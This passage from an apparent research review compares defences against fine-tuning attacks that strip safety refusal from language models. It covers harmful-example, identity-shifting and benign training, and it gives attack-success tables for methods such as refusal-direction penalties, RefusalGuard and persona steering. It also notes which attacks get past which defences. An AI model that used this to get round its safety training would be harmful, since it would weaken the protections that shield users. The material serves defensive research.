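Benign maths and medical data weakened refusal about as much as general instructions did, but they did no such damage in Cao and colleagues' tests on the same model. Differences in training could explain this, but the discrepancy makes these results a poor guide to ordinary fine-tuning. The defence lowered accuracy by about two percentage points on each benign task. After the ten harmful examples, accuracy on maths was 67%, compared with 76% for LoRA, so the edits probably damaged some of the model's existing abilities.

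Neither Du and colleagues nor Asif and Amiri tested identity-shifting data, which is the hardest test for a defence based on the refusal direction. In Leong and colleagues' identity-shifted Llama-2, the signal at the template's last token was nearly unchanged, but the model complied anyway.

### Steering a persona during training

If a new persona is what overrides refusal, a defence could try to keep training from changing the persona. Preventative steering tries this by adding a persona vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. According to Tang and colleagues, this method was recommended in 2025 because it preserved general knowledge, and its effect on refusal was not measured then.

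Tang and colleagues did measure it, but on models trained to be sycophantic or to invent facts. The vector for invented facts restored much of the lost refusal, as the persona experiments showed. The sycophancy vector, which is closer to the obedient agent's servility, had no consistent effect. The table compares models trained without the vector and with it at its highest strength. The XSTest figures cover only the unsafe prompts, not the similar-looking safe ones.

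| Model | HarmBench attack success | Compliance with unsafe XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% → 11.9% | 8.5% → about 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% → 14% | slight rise |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48% → 48% | 42% → 59% |

Even with the more successful vector, the two Qwen models still complied with roughly 25% to 43% of the unsafe XSTest prompts at strengths that brought HarmBench attack success close to zero. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of runs, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed these differences in safety.

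Persona steering has therefore been tested on loss of refusal, but not on any of the three kinds of fine-tuning compared here. The obvious experiment is to add a vector for the obedient agent while training on identity-shifting data, remove it for testing, and then repeat the procedure with the same vector on harmful examples. If the vector protected refusal only with the identity-shifting data, that would be good evidence that the persona matters specifically for that kind of training.

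Such a test would need a random vector as a control, since steering can affect safety by accident. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that steering Qwen2.5-7B towards various unrelated behaviours made every type of jailbreak tried more successful. Removing the refusal direction from the steering vectors helped only a little. A persona vector could likewise weaken or strengthen refusal for reasons unrelated to the persona.

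### Protection against one kind of data says little about the others

The table combines these results with two from earlier experiments. Each cell gives attack success without the defence, then with it, and a dash means that no such test was found in the studies discussed here. The figures are easier to compare along a row than down a column, because models, judges and requests differ.

| Defence | Explicit harmful | Identity-shifting | Benign |
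|---|---|---|---|
| First-token constraint with warm-up, Llama-2-7B | 88.9% → 4.6% | 79.5% → 8.1% | 23.4% → 3.2% |
| Training to refuse partway through an answer, Llama-2-7B | 88.9% → 55.2% | 79.5% → 53.9% | 23.4% → 2.1% |
| Refusal-direction penalty alone, Llama-2-7B | 67.1% → 56.0% | – | 61.2% → 28.8% |
| Strong early penalty and safety examples, Llama-2-7B | 67.1% → 15.2% | – | 61.2% → 12.9% |
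| Frozen safety layers, Llama-2-7B | 67.1% → 76.2% | – | 61.2% → 47.4% |
| RefusalGuard, Llama-3.1-8B | 69–75% → 0.9–2.0% | – | 33–40% → 3.5–5.5% |
| LoRA in place of full training, Llama-3.1-8B | – | 24% → 64% | 75.4% → 2.4% |
| Preventative persona steering | – | – | – |

In the harmful column, the entries for the penalties and the frozen layers are for fine-tuning on a large benign set with a few harmful examples mixed in. The benign figures for the first two rows come from SAMSum.

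Guessing how a defence will perform against an untested kind of fine-tuning can go badly wrong, as results with LoRA show. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA nearly eliminated the damage from training on a hundred Alpaca examples. Yoon and colleagues, using the same model, found that identity-shifting training did far more damage with LoRA than with full training. The two teams used different training settings, so LoRA may not be the whole reason, but nobody could have predicted the second result from the first. Pruning the weights behind harmful answers also held up better against benign data than against thirty harmful examples.

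This is partly because defences rely on features that only some training data has. A filter for harmful examples does nothing when the data contains none. A penalty on harmless answers may reflect little of how the model represents harmful requests, and a slow start helps only if the damage comes early. The strength of the attack matters too. Fine-tuning on SAMSum raised attack success to 23%, so a defence that withstands it has faced much less pressure than a hundred harmful examples would apply.

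A defence that works on all three kinds of data would be valuable to a company that offers fine-tuning, but it would not show that the attacks share a route. A defence can stop every attack by preventing the model from learning much at all, whatever the attacks would have changed inside it. When Qi and colleagues applied their constraint at full strength to every token of the answer, attack success was 3.4% or less after every kind of training, but the model's maths accuracy was 2.1%, down from 25.5% before any training.

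Weaker versions of a defence are more informative because they show where it begins to fail. With a moderate constraint applied equally to every token (β of 0.5), attack success was 7.2% after fine-tuning on harmful examples and 17.1% after fine-tuning on identity-shifting ones. At a fifth of that strength, the rates were 86.2% and 41.6%, so the harmful-example attack was much more sensitive to the strength of the constraint. This could reflect different internal routes, but it would also happen if harmful answers began with words that the aligned model gave a much lower probability than the first words of identity-shifting answers, because the constraint limits how much a word's probability can grow.

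Testing a more specific defence, such as RefusalGuard or the refusal-direction penalty, on identity-shifting data would give a clearer answer. Leong and colleagues' account implies that preserving the refusal signal should help against harmful examples but do little against an identity change, which leaves that signal in place. If the defence also preserved refusal after identity-shifting, either the signal matters more in identity-shifted models than the probes suggested, or the defence works by some means other than preserving the signal.
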